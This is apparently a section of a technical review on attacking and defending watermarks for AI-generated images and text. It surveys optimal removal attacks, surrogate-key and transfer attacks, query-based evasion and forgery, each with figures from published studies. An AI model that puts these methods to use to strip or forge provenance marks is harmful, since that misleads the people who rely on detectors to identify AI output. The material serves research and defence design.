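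The evidence on SynthID-Text, a watermark of this kind, is mixed. Carmona and colleagues' forgers got at most 9% of their texts accepted by a detector with a 5% false positive rate, so they had learned very little. Zhang and colleagues removed more of the watermark with stolen information than without it, but their altered paraphraser may just have changed the text more. A control that steered the paraphraser away from a random list would help separate the two explanations.

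### What a public detector gives away

An attacker learns the most from a detector that returns exact scores. In the 200-token example, turning one green token red lowers z by 1/7.07, or 0.14. The attacker can therefore swap one token for another and tell from the change in score whether their colours differ and, if so, which is green. Jovanović and colleagues exclude this case from their study because exact scores directly expose the lists.

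Yes-or-no answers reveal less per query. If a passage has 140 green tokens, one swap leaves it well above the threshold and doesn't change the answer. An attacker can still learn about individual tokens from a passage close to the threshold, such as one with 129 green tokens, where turning one green token red changes the answer.

The answers also help an attacker who never learns the list, because they show which attempts worked. Sixty random replacements succeed about 54% of the time, so five separate attempts on the original passage have about a 98% chance of at least one success. To do less damage, the attacker could make forty replacements, which succeed about 20% of the time, and 20 such attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. An offline attacker can produce the same 20 versions but doesn't know which one to use. Diaa and colleagues' attacker has this problem, and can pick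 the best of several rewrites only when practising with surrogate keys, not when attacking the provider's text.

A closed detector avoids these leaks but prevents the public from checking content. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for images and audio. For text, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes detection access that starts with researchers.

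### When the attacker's own models are good enough

Diaa and colleagues assume that the attacker's own models write worse text than the provider's. Some assumption like this is necessary because no watermark can stop an attacker who has an equally good unmarked model from using it to generate replacement text.

Christ and colleagues state the assumption mathematically. They watermark an open model by adding a small random number to each bias in its last layer, which has one bias per token in the vocabulary, and then release the altered model. The attacker sees the altered biases and has to guess the originals. In the proof, the attacker's beliefs about the originals follow a normal distribution centred on the altered values, so the attacker has no idea in which direction the originals lie. Removing the watermark then takes a much larger change than embedding it did, by a factor that grows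 almost as fast as the square root of the vocabulary size. They measure lost quality by the distance from the original biases, and by that measure a change this large makes the model bad. The proof does not cover an attacker who has the original model or can train an equally good one.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are some months behind the strongest public models. That difference hardly matters for a routine essay or a product review, so somebody who wants unmarked text of this kind can generate it with an open model instead of attacking a watermark. The assumption is more plausible for difficult work that only the newest models do well.

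A model that is worse at producing a text may still be good enough at rewording it. A model that could not have found a long mathematical argument, for instance, might still paraphrase it correctly. Diaa and colleagues used paraphrasers with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters against text from models with up to 70 billion. The impossibility proof in *Watermarks in the Sand* assumes only that the attacker can judge quality and make small changes that usually preserve it, which doesn't require an equally capable model. A test that gives the attacker a weaker model should therefore measure both how well that model writes from scratch and how well it rewrites.

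An attacker whose models are as good as the provider's still has a reason to remove a watermark when they need one particular item. Someone who wants to present a widely shared AI-generated picture as a real photograph cannot use a different picture, and a better image model would help them alter the original without visible damage. A watermark also still identifies the output of people who do not try to remove it.

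Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word removes its text watermark, but adds that it is debatable whether the result is still AI-generated. That doubt is reasonable if a person does the rewriting. If an open model that adds no watermark does it, the text is still entirely AI-generated, but the detector finds no watermark.

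## Cases where the strongest attack can be calculated exactly

When the detector's formula is simple and the attacker has the watermark key, a short calculation gives the strongest attack without a search. For example, unmarking the 200-token passage takes 12 swaps, and fewer would not be enough because each swap lowers the green count by one. For images, the strongest attack is the smallest change to the pixels that lowers the score to the threshold.

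### A linear detector

Write an image as a list of n numbers, x, and let the key be another list of n numbers, k. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and k has length 1. The simplest detector multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

s(x) = k · x

It flags the image if this score is above a threshold τ. If the attacker adds a change d, the score becomes k · x + k · d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, k · d cannot be lower than −‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of the change. Bringing the score down to τ therefore requires

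‖d‖ ≥ s(x) − τ

The change d = −(s(x) − τ)k lowers the score to the threshold τ and has the minimum possible length, s(x) − τ, so it is the optimal attack. With a score of 12 and a threshold of 5, it has length 7 and points in the opposite direction to the key.

An attacker without the key could add random noise instead. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction barely lines up with the key, and the product of k and a random list of length 1 is typically about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The noise therefore needs a length of 700 to produce a typical shift of 7, and half of all shifts raise the score. At length 700, the attack succeeds about 16% of the time, and the success rate stays below 50% however strong the noise is.

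An attacker who partly knows the key can close most of this gap. If the attacker's estimate is 60 degrees from the real key, pushing against the estimate takes a length of 7 / cos 60° = 14, only twice the minimum. Bas and Furon therefore measure security by the chance of guessing any key that works as well as the real one, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*.

### The cone in Broken Arrows

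A linear detector has a weakness that requires no knowledge of the key. Dimming the image to 5/12 of its brightness multiplies every entry of x by 5/12, which takes the score from 12 to 5. The designer can prevent this by dividing the score by the length of the list, so that only its direction matters:

cos θ = |k · r| / ‖r‖

Here r is a list of M features that the detector extracts from the image, and θ is the angle between r and the key. The detector flags the image if θ is below a limit θ₀. The values of r that lead to a flag fill a cone around the key and, because of the absolute value, a second cone on the opposite side. Dimming the image shortens r but does not change θ.

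*Broken Arrows* (Furon and Bas, 2008) describes a watermark with such a detector, built for the second round of BOWS, a public watermark-breaking contest. The watermark applies a theory of optimal detection from *Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources* (Merhav and Sabbag, 2007). In the version that Gesny and Giboulot tested, the detector starts from 60,492 wavelet coefficients, which describe the image's detail at different scales and positions. It uses secret directions to reduce them to M = 128 features, then compares these with 50 secret cones. The embedder picks the cone nearest to the image and pushes the image as far inside as the distortion limit allows.

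If the features of unmarked images point in random directions, the false positive rate for one key is

P = 1 − I(cos² θ₀; 1/2, (M − 1)/2)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics software. Researchers had relied on numerical approximations until Furon, Jégourel and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique*, pointed out this closed form. For 20 features and a limit of cos θ₀ = 0.95, it gives 4.7 in 100 billion. Checking a rate that low by simple counting would take trillions of trials.

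For 128 features and a false positive rate of one in a million, the formula gives a limit of about 65.5 degrees. The limit can be this wide because nearly every direction in 128 dimensions is close to a right angle from any given key. With 50 cones, the false positive rate can be up to 50 times as high, so each cone has to be narrowed to about 62 degrees to keep the total at one in a million.

The shortest way out of a cone lies in the plane containing r and the key, and meets the cone's surface at a right angle. If r has length R, simple trigonometry gives

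smallest change = R sin(θ₀ − θ)

Suppose R = 20, θ = 35.5° and θ₀ = 65.5°. The smallest change has length 20 × sin 30° = 10. Pushing straight against the key, which was optimal for the linear detector, would require a change of about 11. *Broken Arrows* measures robustness by the distance to the nearest border point, so the embedder maximises the same distance that a fully informed attacker will try to minimise.

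### An exact optimum against a gradient search

Gesny and Giboulot used the closed-form attack to compare Broken Arrows with two neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark. They marked 200 photographs with each method at 42 decibels and set the false positive rate to one in a million. For Broken Arrows, they gave the attacker the key and calculated the optimal attack. Neural detectors have no such formula, so the attacker used up to 250 queries per image to follow the gradient of the detector's output, which shows how each pixel affects the score.

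The calculated attack on Broken Arrows had to distort images to around 40 decibels before it succeeded on every one. The gradient search against the neural detectors succeeded at close to 60 decibels, where the typical pixel error is ten times smaller. If anything, the comparison makes the neural methods look more robust than they are, because a search can miss the smallest successful change, which a correct formula always finds.

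The figure of 40 decibels must be approximate. Restoring the original photograph, a change of 42 decibels, should evade detection in all but about one case in a million, so the smallest successful change is almost never larger than that. For the most resistant images, even an attacker with the key could do little better than restore the original. A change about one-eighth the size of the watermark was enough to evade the neural detectors.

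Rounding pixel values to save an image as an 8-bit file alone adds an error of about 59 decibels. To stay at 60 decibels in a saved file, an attacker would have to change pixel values by whole levels, for example by changing about 6.5% of them by one level each. An attack calculated with unrounded values might therefore need to be somewhat larger in practice, though it could grow considerably from 60 decibels before reaching 42.

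Gesny and Giboulot attribute the difference to neural detectors being trained on a limited number of images. This leaves blind spots where a tiny change makes the detector miss the watermark, and an attacker can follow gradients directly to them. The cone has no blind spots because its shape comes from a formula.

The advantage of Broken Arrows shrank as the attacker's access to the detector decreased. With only yes-or-no answers and 2,000 queries per image, the attacker still needed a change nearly 15 decibels larger to beat Broken Arrows than to beat the neural methods. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot because the search method was designed for detectors with nearly flat borders, which Broken Arrows has. They found that the search began from much worse starting points than it did against Video Seal, and a bad start slows later progress.

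A third attacker had no access to the detector and used a substitute signal to guide or stop the attack. Broken Arrows was the most secure method when the attacked image stayed at 35 decibels or better, but Video Seal was more secure when the attacker accepted more distortion. One attack, guided by a model trained to judge images, had no effect on Broken Arrows. Another passed parts of the image through a neural compressor, which discarded the medium-scale detail that contains much of the Broken Arrows signal.

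An attacker with no feedback had to degrade the image to 30 decibels or worse to remove any of the three watermarks. Video Seal was slightly more robust than the other two, and only TrustMark failed under very heavy JPEG compression. Regenerating the image with a diffusion model, which changes the pixels a lot but in ways people may not mind, worked equally well against all three.

The tests left out cropping, rotation and other geometric edits, which modern methods usually handle. Gesny and Giboulot argue that designers can add protection against such edits to any watermark, but they did not test Broken Arrows with that protection. They also converted the neural methods Video Seal and TrustMark, which were built to carry messages of 256 and 100 bits, into detectors that only decide whether a mark is present. The results are good evidence that a learned detector is fragile once an attacker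 can examine it, but weaker evidence about which watermark a provider should use.

### A smallest change that spoils the picture

An exact optimum is of little use if the distortion measure is poorly chosen, as the scheme by Gunn, Zhao and Song illustrates. This scheme hides a codeword in the signs of a diffusion model's starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The detector estimates these numbers from the image and checks whether enough of their signs match a codeword.

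The numbers closest to zero need the smallest push to change sign. An attacker who can recover the starting noise can identify them without the key. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* that flipping these first, and moving each one barely past zero, flips as many signs as any change of that length can, apart from a small fixed overhead. The whole list has a length of about 128. A change of length 8 made this way flips 19.5% of the signs, while random noise of the same length flips 1.9%.

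The attack produces poor images because it piles up values next to zero, while the model is designed for normally distributed noise. Lee and colleagues found the result at length 8 so poor that they dropped this attack from their image tests. They instead used a variant that keeps the distribution normal and produces usable images, although it is clearly weaker at the same length, flipping only 12.3% of the signs.

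Even the variant failed on most of the 100 images in a test where the attacker estimated the starting noise without knowing the prompt. It evaded detection on 31% at length 8 and 43% at length 12, compared with 3% and 14% for random noise. The outcome also depends on more than which signs the attacker flips in the starting noise, because the detector has to estimate the noise again from the finished image and makes its own errors.

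Lee and colleagues propose a defence that hides which directions are easiest to attack. The provider applies a secret random rotation to the marked list before generating the image and reverses the rotation before checking for the mark. An attacker can then no longer tell from values near zero in the rotated list which signs are easy to flip. The researchers prove that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than random noise of the same length, provided that the marked lists look random to anyone without the key and that everything within a certain distance of a codeword counts as marked. In the linear example, the rotation increases the length of the change an attacker needs from 7 to about 700.

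The defence adds about 8.5% to the time it takes to generate an image. Its proof covers an attacker who can collect marked samples but not one who can query the detector. Lee and colleagues suspect that enough queries could reveal the rotation. The theorem also compares attacks by how much they change the starting noise, which is an unreliable guide to image quality, as the poor images showed. It therefore does not rule out a large change to the noise that leaves the picture looking fine.

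### When the embedder optimises too

A designer who can predict the best attack can change the watermark to make that attack less effective. Su and Girod (2000) study this for a detector that correlates the image with the key and an attacker who may only filter the image and add noise. The best attack is to apply a Wiener filter, which makes the best linear estimate of a signal from a noisy version of it, and then add noise. The designer's best response is to give the watermark the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the original image, because that makes the watermark hardest to estimate.

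*Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) presents an early model of information hiding as a game between a hider and an attacker. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) develops this model into a general theory. The hider takes original data U, such as an image, and produces a marked version X that contains a message. The attacker turns X into Y. The hider's distortion is limited to D₁ and the attacker's to D₂. A decoder with the key then tries to read the message from Y.

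The hider wants the longest message that the decoder can still read reliably, and the attacker wants to make it as short as possible. The hider moves first, so the value of the game, called the hiding capacity, is a maximum over the hider's methods of the minimum over attacks:

C = max over hiders, min over attackers, of I(X; Y | U)

I is mutual information, here the number of bits that Y reveals about X to somebody who already has U. This version assumes that the decoder has the original. A detector for AI-generated content usually does not, so the quantity becomes I(V; Y) − I(V; U), where V is a codeword the hider chooses to suit the original. The first term is the number of bits that the attacked content reveals about the codeword, and the second is the number of bits lost by fitting the codeword to the original.

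The value of this game can depend on who moves first, unlike in many two-player games, because the hider's choice determines which attacks stay within the attacker's limit. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026), which extends the game to content that can change its form while keeping its meaning, argues that for this reason a standard theorem for swapping the maximum and the minimum does not directly apply. Putting the hider first also matches Kerckhoffs's principle.

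### The Gaussian solution

Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, solved the game for original data drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². They measured distortion as the average squared change per number. Let A be the average squared value of the marked data, and let c = 1 − D₂/A. The optimal attack multiplies the marked data by c and adds independent normal noise with variance c × D₂.

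If A = 100 and D₂ = 10, then c = 0.9. Shrinking the data causes a distortion of 0.1² × 100 = 1, and the noise adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the total equals the limit of 10. The same two operations describe the best possible lossy compression of normally distributed data, which discards as much information as the distortion limit allows. O'Sullivan and colleagues had already equated optimal attacks with data compression in 1998.

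This attack doesn't use the key or the message. The attacker only has to measure A from the marked data, whereas the optimal attack on a linear detector needs the key. The difference arises because the hider in this game uses a randomly generated code, so an attacker without the key can't find a direction in which a small distortion does disproportionate damage to the watermark. The binary example in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* has an even simpler solution. If the original data are fair coin flips and distortion is the share of bits changed, the optimal attack flips each bit at random with probability D₂.

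The capacity in the Gaussian game, in bits per number, is

C = max over A of ½ log₂(1 + (1 − D₂/A) b / D₂)

where b = D₁ − (A − σ² − D₁)² / (4σ²) is the part of the hider's change that is uncorrelated with the original data. Take σ² = 10, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 5, so that the attacker may cause five times as much distortion as the hider. The best choice of A is about 12.1 and the capacity is about 0.078 bits per number. In a long list of 10,000 numbers, that is roughly 780 bits, far more than a user number requires. The strongest attack within the limit still leaves a readable watermark.

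An attacker who only adds noise does worse. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the capacity against this attacker is ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂), or 0.132 bits per number in the same example. Shrinking the data as well cuts the capacity by another 41%, so a test that used only added noise would overstate the watermark's capacity. The difference is small when the distortion limits are much smaller than σ², because c is then close to 1.

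In this model, the capacity reaches zero only when D₂ is at least (σ + √D₁)², or about 17.3 in the example, which is enough distortion to replace even the strongest marked data with zeros. But under squared error, every other change also counts as damage, including a fresh image of the same scene that a viewer would accept.

### What the solution assumes

The capacities above require every attacked item to stay within D₂. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that if both players only have to meet their limits on average, the capacity is zero, because the attacker can concentrate all the allowed distortion on a few items. With A = 100 and D₂ = 10, for example, the attacker can replace 10% of the items with zeros and leave the rest alone, and no code can then push the decoder's error rate towards zero.

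Moulin and O'Sullivan obtain positive capacities even though they use an average limit. This is possible because the attack is assumed to be memoryless, meaning that it treats each number independently. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) states this assumption and derives their formula as a special case of a more general result. A memoryless attacker cannot choose to ruin one whole item and spare the next, and over a long list the total distortion settles near its average.

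Later work removed some of these restrictions. In *On the capacity game of public watermarking systems*, Somekh-Baruch and Merhav (2002) assume that the attacker knows the hider's method, while the hider and decoder know nothing about the attack. According to *Game-theoretic Analysis to Content-adaptive Reversible Watermarking* (2019), Somekh-Baruch and Merhav's extension of the game also drops the requirement that attacks be memoryless. Cohen and Lapidoth also assume that the decoder does not know the attack, and they show that knowing it would not raise the capacity.

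Cohen and Lapidoth prove that, under mild conditions, normally distributed original data are the best case for the hider, because no other data of the same power have a higher capacity. In their example, every number in the original data is either +σ or −σ, so the attacker can erase any small change by rounding each marked number to the nearer of the two values. Real images are not lists of independent normal draws, so the Gaussian capacity can be too high for them.

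Moulin and O'Sullivan at first got the optimum for the Gaussian game wrong because they fixed A at σ² + D₁, when the hider can do better by choosing A freely. In the example above, this mistake would lower the calculated capacity from 0.078 to 0.075 bits per number. A later version of their work matched Cohen and Lapidoth's result.

Capacity, which measures how much the decoder can read, is also a stricter goal than many providers need, because they may only want to know whether a mark is there. *The zero rate spread spectrum watermarking game* uses detection performance as the payoff instead. Both players' best strategies are again Gaussian, and each player divides a distortion budget among the signal's components. The hider has to balance favouring the components that help detection most against spreading the mark out so that the attacker cannot concentrate on a few.

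An attack outside the model can also beat a calculated optimum. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Le Guelvouit, Furon and Cayre, 2008) describes an attack derived from game theory that the team entered in the first BOWS contest, where entrants had to remove the watermark from three images with the least pixel error. The attack formula required them to estimate the watermark's strength in each part of the image. They came third with an average of 35.24 decibels. The winning team used the outputs of the contest's online detector and reached 39.22 decibels, a typical pixel error about 37% smaller. The theoretical attack was optimal only for an attacker without those outputs, and only if the estimates of the watermark were right.

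### Recent results for generative models

*On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) models a watermark embedded in an image generator's internal representation and an attacker who may pass the result through a generator again. In a simplified Gaussian version, the permitted attacks are those whose output keeps the right Gaussian distribution, a property that the minimum-distortion attack on starting noise lacked. Regeneration is the strongest of these attacks, and a single code reaches the capacity against all of them. The capacity falls to zero once the permitted distortion reaches a stated level.

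Two recent optimality results for language models address different problems. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) solves a max-min problem, but the minimum is over next-token probabilities, not over an attacker's edits to the text. It looks for the watermark that works best when those probabilities are least favourable, subject to a cap on the probability of the most likely token. The analysis covers one token at a time. If the key supplies one random bit per token and the watermark leaves the token's probabilities unchanged on average, a detector can be right at most 75% of the time when classifying equal numbers of marked and unmarked tokens.

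He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, take the detector as given and optimise only the embedder. The detector may flag at most a share α of ordinary outputs and miss at most a share β of marked ones. They then ask how little the watermark can alter the model's output distribution. Measured by KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another, the minimum is

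(1 − β) log((1 − β)/α) + β log(β/(1 − α))

For α = 1% and β = 5%, this is about 6 bits per complete output. The optimal embedder multiplies the probability of every flagged output by 95 and divides the probability of every other output by about 20.

The miss rate β covers only unaltered text, and the formula does not include the number of edits that separate a flagged text from an unflagged one. Suppose the detector computes a random-looking number from the whole text and the key, and flags the 1% of texts with the highest numbers. An embedder could reach the minimum that He and colleagues derived, but changing a single word would produce a new number, and the text would escape detection 99% of the time.

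## Attacks on image watermarks learned with surrogate keys

The optimal attacks on linear and cone-shaped detectors came from a formula that uses the watermark key, but most attackers don't have the key and most image detectors have no such formula. To get around both problems, Lukas and colleagues had the attacker build an imitation of the detector with their own key and optimise the attack against that imitation.

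### An imitation detector

The attacker uses a surrogate key to watermark images from a public generator. Because the attacker knows the key and message for each image, they can easily check whether an attack has removed the watermark.

To improve an attack efficiently, the attacker also needs the gradient of the detector's output. Three of the five watermarks in the study had detectors that could provide this gradient, but the other two, which hide bits in an image's wavelet coefficients, did not. For these two, Lukas and colleagues trained a neural network to read the messages in images marked with the surrogate key. The attacker can use this network in place of the detector, as a differentiable surrogate key.

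They optimised two kinds of attack. The first changes each pixel of a single image by at most a fixed amount, so that the message the imitation detector decodes differs as much as possible from the one it decoded originally. This optimisation has to be repeated for every image. The second uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The attacker tunes the autoencoder in advance on images with many different messages, so that the reconstructions look like the originals but lose the message. The tuned autoencoder can then process any image without further optimisation.

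In both attacks, the attacker trains on a different generator and key as approximations of the real ones. The objective is an average over all possible keys, but Lukas and colleagues found that a single surrogate key was enough.

### Five watermarks on Stable Diffusion

In an experiment by Lukas and colleagues, the provider ran Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the attacker had version 1.1, an earlier model with less training. They tested Tree-Ring, two wavelet watermarks (DWT and DWT-SVD) and two neural watermarks (RivaGAN and WDM). They drew three secret keys for each watermark and measured detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

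The tuned autoencoder cut detection to 0.8% for DWT, 1.9% for DWT-SVD, 2.0% for WDM and 6.3% for RivaGAN. A detector with this threshold flags 1% of unmarked images, so the DWT mark was effectively gone. The autoencoder also worked against Tree-Ring, but the single-image attack damaged the images less, cutting detection to 5.2% while changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels. Optimising the attacks took less than one hour on one graphics processor. Standard scores for realism and for fit to the prompt stayed the same. Blurring, JPEG compression, cropping, rotation and other ordinary edits could not evade detection without spoiling the image.

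The single-image attack failed against WDM and RivaGAN, even with changes of up to 10 levels per pixel. A control autoencoder that had not been tuned against the surrogate key failed against every watermark except DWT, which shows that compressing and reconstructing an image was not enough to remove the other four.

The experiment is a weak test of whether an attack carries over from one generator to another. WDM is meant to be trained into the generator, but that would have taken 150 to 1,000 processor-days, so Lukas and colleagues added it to finished images instead. Four of the five watermarks were therefore added after generation, and the generator only supplied the images for them. The fifth, Tree-Ring, depends on the generator because its detector runs the diffusion model in reverse, but the two generators in that test were versions of the same model.

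### What success with one key implies

Lukas and colleagues infer a design flaw from these results. They argue that if key generation were random enough, an attack prepared with one key should not work against another, so the key seems to have little effect.

This reasoning is sound for the linear detector in the earlier 10,000-dimensional example. A change of length 7 aimed at the surrogate key would typically move the real score by only 0.07, but the attacker needs to move it by 7.

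Other watermarks can fail even when their keys are highly random. Suppose a key assigns a random sign, plus or minus, to each of 100 known wavelet coefficients. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys, far too many to guess, but setting those coefficients to zero erases the mark for all of them. An attacker can learn which coefficients matter by practising with a single surrogate key. To stop this attack, the key would have to determine which coefficients carry the signal as well as their signs.

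Lukas and colleagues say the single-image attack failed against WDM and RivaGAN because the two methods' keys are sufficiently random. If that is right, a lack of randomness cannot explain why the autoencoder, tuned with one surrogate key, removed both watermarks. The autoencoder had no cap on how far it could change a pixel, so it may have damaged every place where any key could have hidden the signal.

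A provider could measure how much protection a key's secrecy gives by optimising the same attack once against surrogate keys and once against the real key, then comparing how much each version must distort the image to succeed. If the amounts are equal, keeping the key secret gives no protection against that attack.

### When the imitation is less exact

In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) varied how closely the attacker's model resembled the provider's. They studied image generators that work like language models, building a picture from a sequence of visual tokens. Three watermarks for these generators, IndexMark, WMAR and ClusterMark, use green lists. Their detectors pass the image through an encoder to recover the tokens, then count the green ones.

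The attacker makes small pixel changes that move a stand-in encoder's output for the image away from its original value. Müller and colleagues tried this with unrelated encoders, the provider's encoder before its final fine-tuning, and the provider's actual encoder. The table gives the median p-value after each attack.

| Watermark | No attack | Unrelated encoder | Close relative | Provider's encoder |
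|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndexMark | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| WMAR | 1 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| ClusterMark | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.0000004 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.01, a closely related encoder gets the typical image past all three detectors, while an unrelated encoder gets it past only WMAR's. Distortion was about 32 decibels in every case, so the difference comes from the choice of encoder. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, who could check the image against the real detector every ten steps and keep the best version.

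A closer imitation of the provider's encoder did not always help the attacker. Another attack re-encoded the image and replaced its tokens with similar ones. Against ClusterMark, this worked worse with the provider's encoder (median p-value 0.00002) than with unrelated encoders (0.025), because ClusterMark gives similar tokens the same colour.

A fourth watermark, BitMark, was much harder to remove. It favours certain patterns in the bits from which the generator builds an image. Even with the provider's encoder, the general attack left 93% of images detectable. When the attacker also knew which patterns BitMark favours, detection fell to zero, with a distortion of only 46 decibels. These patterns are easy to guess, because by default BitMark favours two of the four possible two-bit patterns, which allows only six combinations. BitMark therefore withstood most attacks with almost no key,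 probably because it biases so many bits, as Müller and colleagues suggest. The success or failure of a surrogate attack is thus poor evidence of how random a watermark's key is.

BitMark was also easier to forge. With one unrelated encoder, the attacker got the detector to flag 88% of ordinary photographs as marked. Forging the three green-list marks worked only in some cases where the attacker had the provider's encoder.

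### Many surrogate decoders at once

For watermarks with a trained encoder and decoder, the attacker can train a similar pair and attack the decoder from that pair. Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023) tried this with one surrogate decoder in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* and had limited success. Separately trained decoders extract different messages from the same image, so a change that causes errors in one may not affect the other.

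In *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained up to 100 surrogate decoders and looked for a single change that would make all of them misread the image. A change that works on many decoders is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Computing a separate change for each surrogate and averaging the results did not work, because averaging spoiled the patterns that made each change effective. The attacker did not know the provider's network design, message length or training data, and could not query the detector.

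Forty surrogates were enough to evade detection every time when the provider's decoder had the same design as the surrogates and used a 30-bit message. When the decoder had a different network design, the attack needed 60. Hu and colleagues then built surrogates from two watermarking methods and used them to attack five. With 100 surrogates, the evasion rate was above 77% for each of the five. Most earlier attacks of this type had an evasion rate of zero in the same tests.

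However, the changes were large. The biggest change to any pixel averaged 9% of the brightness range in the easiest case and 14% with the different network design. The attack's limit was 25%, whereas the single-image attack by Lukas and colleagues had failed with a limit of about 4%. Hu and colleagues report a structural similarity above 0.92 at the loosest limit, on a scale where 1 means identical.

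They also derived bounds on how well the provider's decoder can read an attacked image. Let β be the probability that it reads a given bit correctly before the attack, and let p be the probability that the attack flips its reading, given what the surrogates now read. The probability of a correct reading after the attack is then

at least max(β − p, 0) and at most 1 − |β + p − 1|

For a 30-bit message, Hu and colleagues use a detector that flags an image when at least 26 or at most 4 bits match, which keeps the false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. If β = 0.98 and p = 0.5, each bit is correct with a probability between 0.48 and 0.52, so about 15 bits match and the image should evade detection. At the same β, about 27 bits match if p = 0.1 and only one or two match if p = 0.95, so the detector flags the image in both cases. The theory therefore predicts that the attack succeeds when it flips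 a moderate share of the provider's bits.

An attacker cannot use this prediction in advance, because estimating p requires the provider's decoder. The derivation also assumes that each bit the provider's decoder reads depends only on the bits in the same position in the surrogates' messages, but there is no obvious reason for separately trained networks to use a given position in related ways. For bits beyond the length of the surrogates' messages, the bounds are 0 and 1, so they exclude no possible result. Yet 30-bit surrogates worked against 64-bit messages, so the attack succeeds in cases the theory does not explain. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work against an entirely new kind of watermark.

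### Querying the provider's detector

An attacker who can query the real detector does not need an imitation of it. The attack by Jiang and colleagues uses only the detector's yes-or-no answers. It starts with a copy of the image that has been compressed or otherwise altered so heavily that the detector no longer flags it. It then moves this copy back towards the marked image in small steps, keeping only versions that the detector still does not flag. It stops when the queries run out or the distortion begins to grow again.

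The attack always produces an image that evades detection, so the evasion rate is 100% whatever the watermark. A fair comparison between watermarks has to use the distortion that remains after a fixed number of queries, as Gesny and Giboulot did. Jiang and colleagues found that training the watermark's networks to withstand altered images forces the attacker to make larger changes, but these were still small enough to preserve image quality.

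### Too few matching bits

Jiang and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the provider's decoder but does not know the secret message. The attacker can read the bits from the marked image and look for a small change that flips every one. If the attacker finds such a change, a detector that flags only unusually high agreement with the secret message will always miss the image.

Jiang and colleagues proposed the two-sided test to catch such inverted messages. It also flags unusually low agreement, so the flipping attack always fails against it. The attacker can instead steer the image towards a random message, which will match about half of the provider's message, whatever that message is. With 30 bits and the limits given above, a random message would set off the two-sided detector only about 6 times in 100,000.

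Ye and colleagues measured how much the choice of test affects results. They attacked 5,000 images from each of four published watermarking systems and scored the results with an exact two-sided test at a significance level of 1%. For a 48-bit message, this test does not flag an image as watermarked if 15 to 33 bits match. On all four systems, the attack that inverts the message had a detection rate of 0% under a one-sided rule and 100% under the two-sided test. An attack designed to leave slightly fewer than half the bits matching had two-sided detection rates of 0% to 5%. It also did less damage, because it didn't need to keep flipping bits once the image would escape detection. For the Stable Signature watermark, image quality after this attack was 38.0 decibels, compared with 35.1 after inversion, where a higher value means less distortion.

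The one-sided rule in this comparison is unrealistic because it flags any image with more than half its bits matching. With 48 bits, that would include about 44% of unmarked images. The main finding still holds, because a one-sided test with a sensible threshold would also miss every inverted message.

One attack on HiDDeN, a 30-bit watermark, left an average of 6 matching bits, outside the passing range of 8 to 22, yet 18% of the images passed.

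A provider can also test how much the decoder's confidence varies from bit to bit, as well as counting matching bits. When Ye and colleagues added this test, detection of attacked Stable Signature images rose from 3% to 64%. Detection fell to 9% when they changed the attack to reproduce the normal variation, so the test was useful mainly against an attacker who did not know about it.

These attacks require the decoder's gradients and a good estimate of the secret message, which few outsiders would have. The estimate need not be exact, since the provider still detected only 5% of the attacked images when 20% of the estimated bits were wrong.

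### Which watermarks hold up in 2026

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, which tested 32 image watermarks against 34 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.01% and found that no watermark survived every attack.

| Attack | Mostly survive | Mostly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops | Recent neural watermarks | Older wavelet watermarks |
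| Rotation by 30 degrees | Watermarks that can realign the image | Many that withstand other edits |
| Regeneration with a generative model | Some starting-noise marks, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive | Most marks on finished images |
| Adding a second mark by the same method | Keyed marks, if the second key is different | Most neural marks on finished images |

The last row gives some direct evidence that a key helps protect a watermark from being overwritten. Most neural watermarks for finished images have no key, so anyone with the software can overwrite the message. In the keyed methods, adding a second watermark with a different key leaves the first one readable.

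Among watermarks added to finished images, StegaStamp was the most robust overall but changed the images most. Robust-Wide was nearly as robust and less visible. InvisMark was the hardest to see, at about 50 decibels, and did fairly well against the attacks. Watermarks added during generation had very little effect on the quality scores. As a group, Tree-Ring images were slightly closer to real photographs than unmarked images from the same model were. Gunn and colleagues had found that Tree-Ring reduces quality and variety. The two findings may be compatible, because the scores in WARP do not measure how much the images for one prompt resemble each other.

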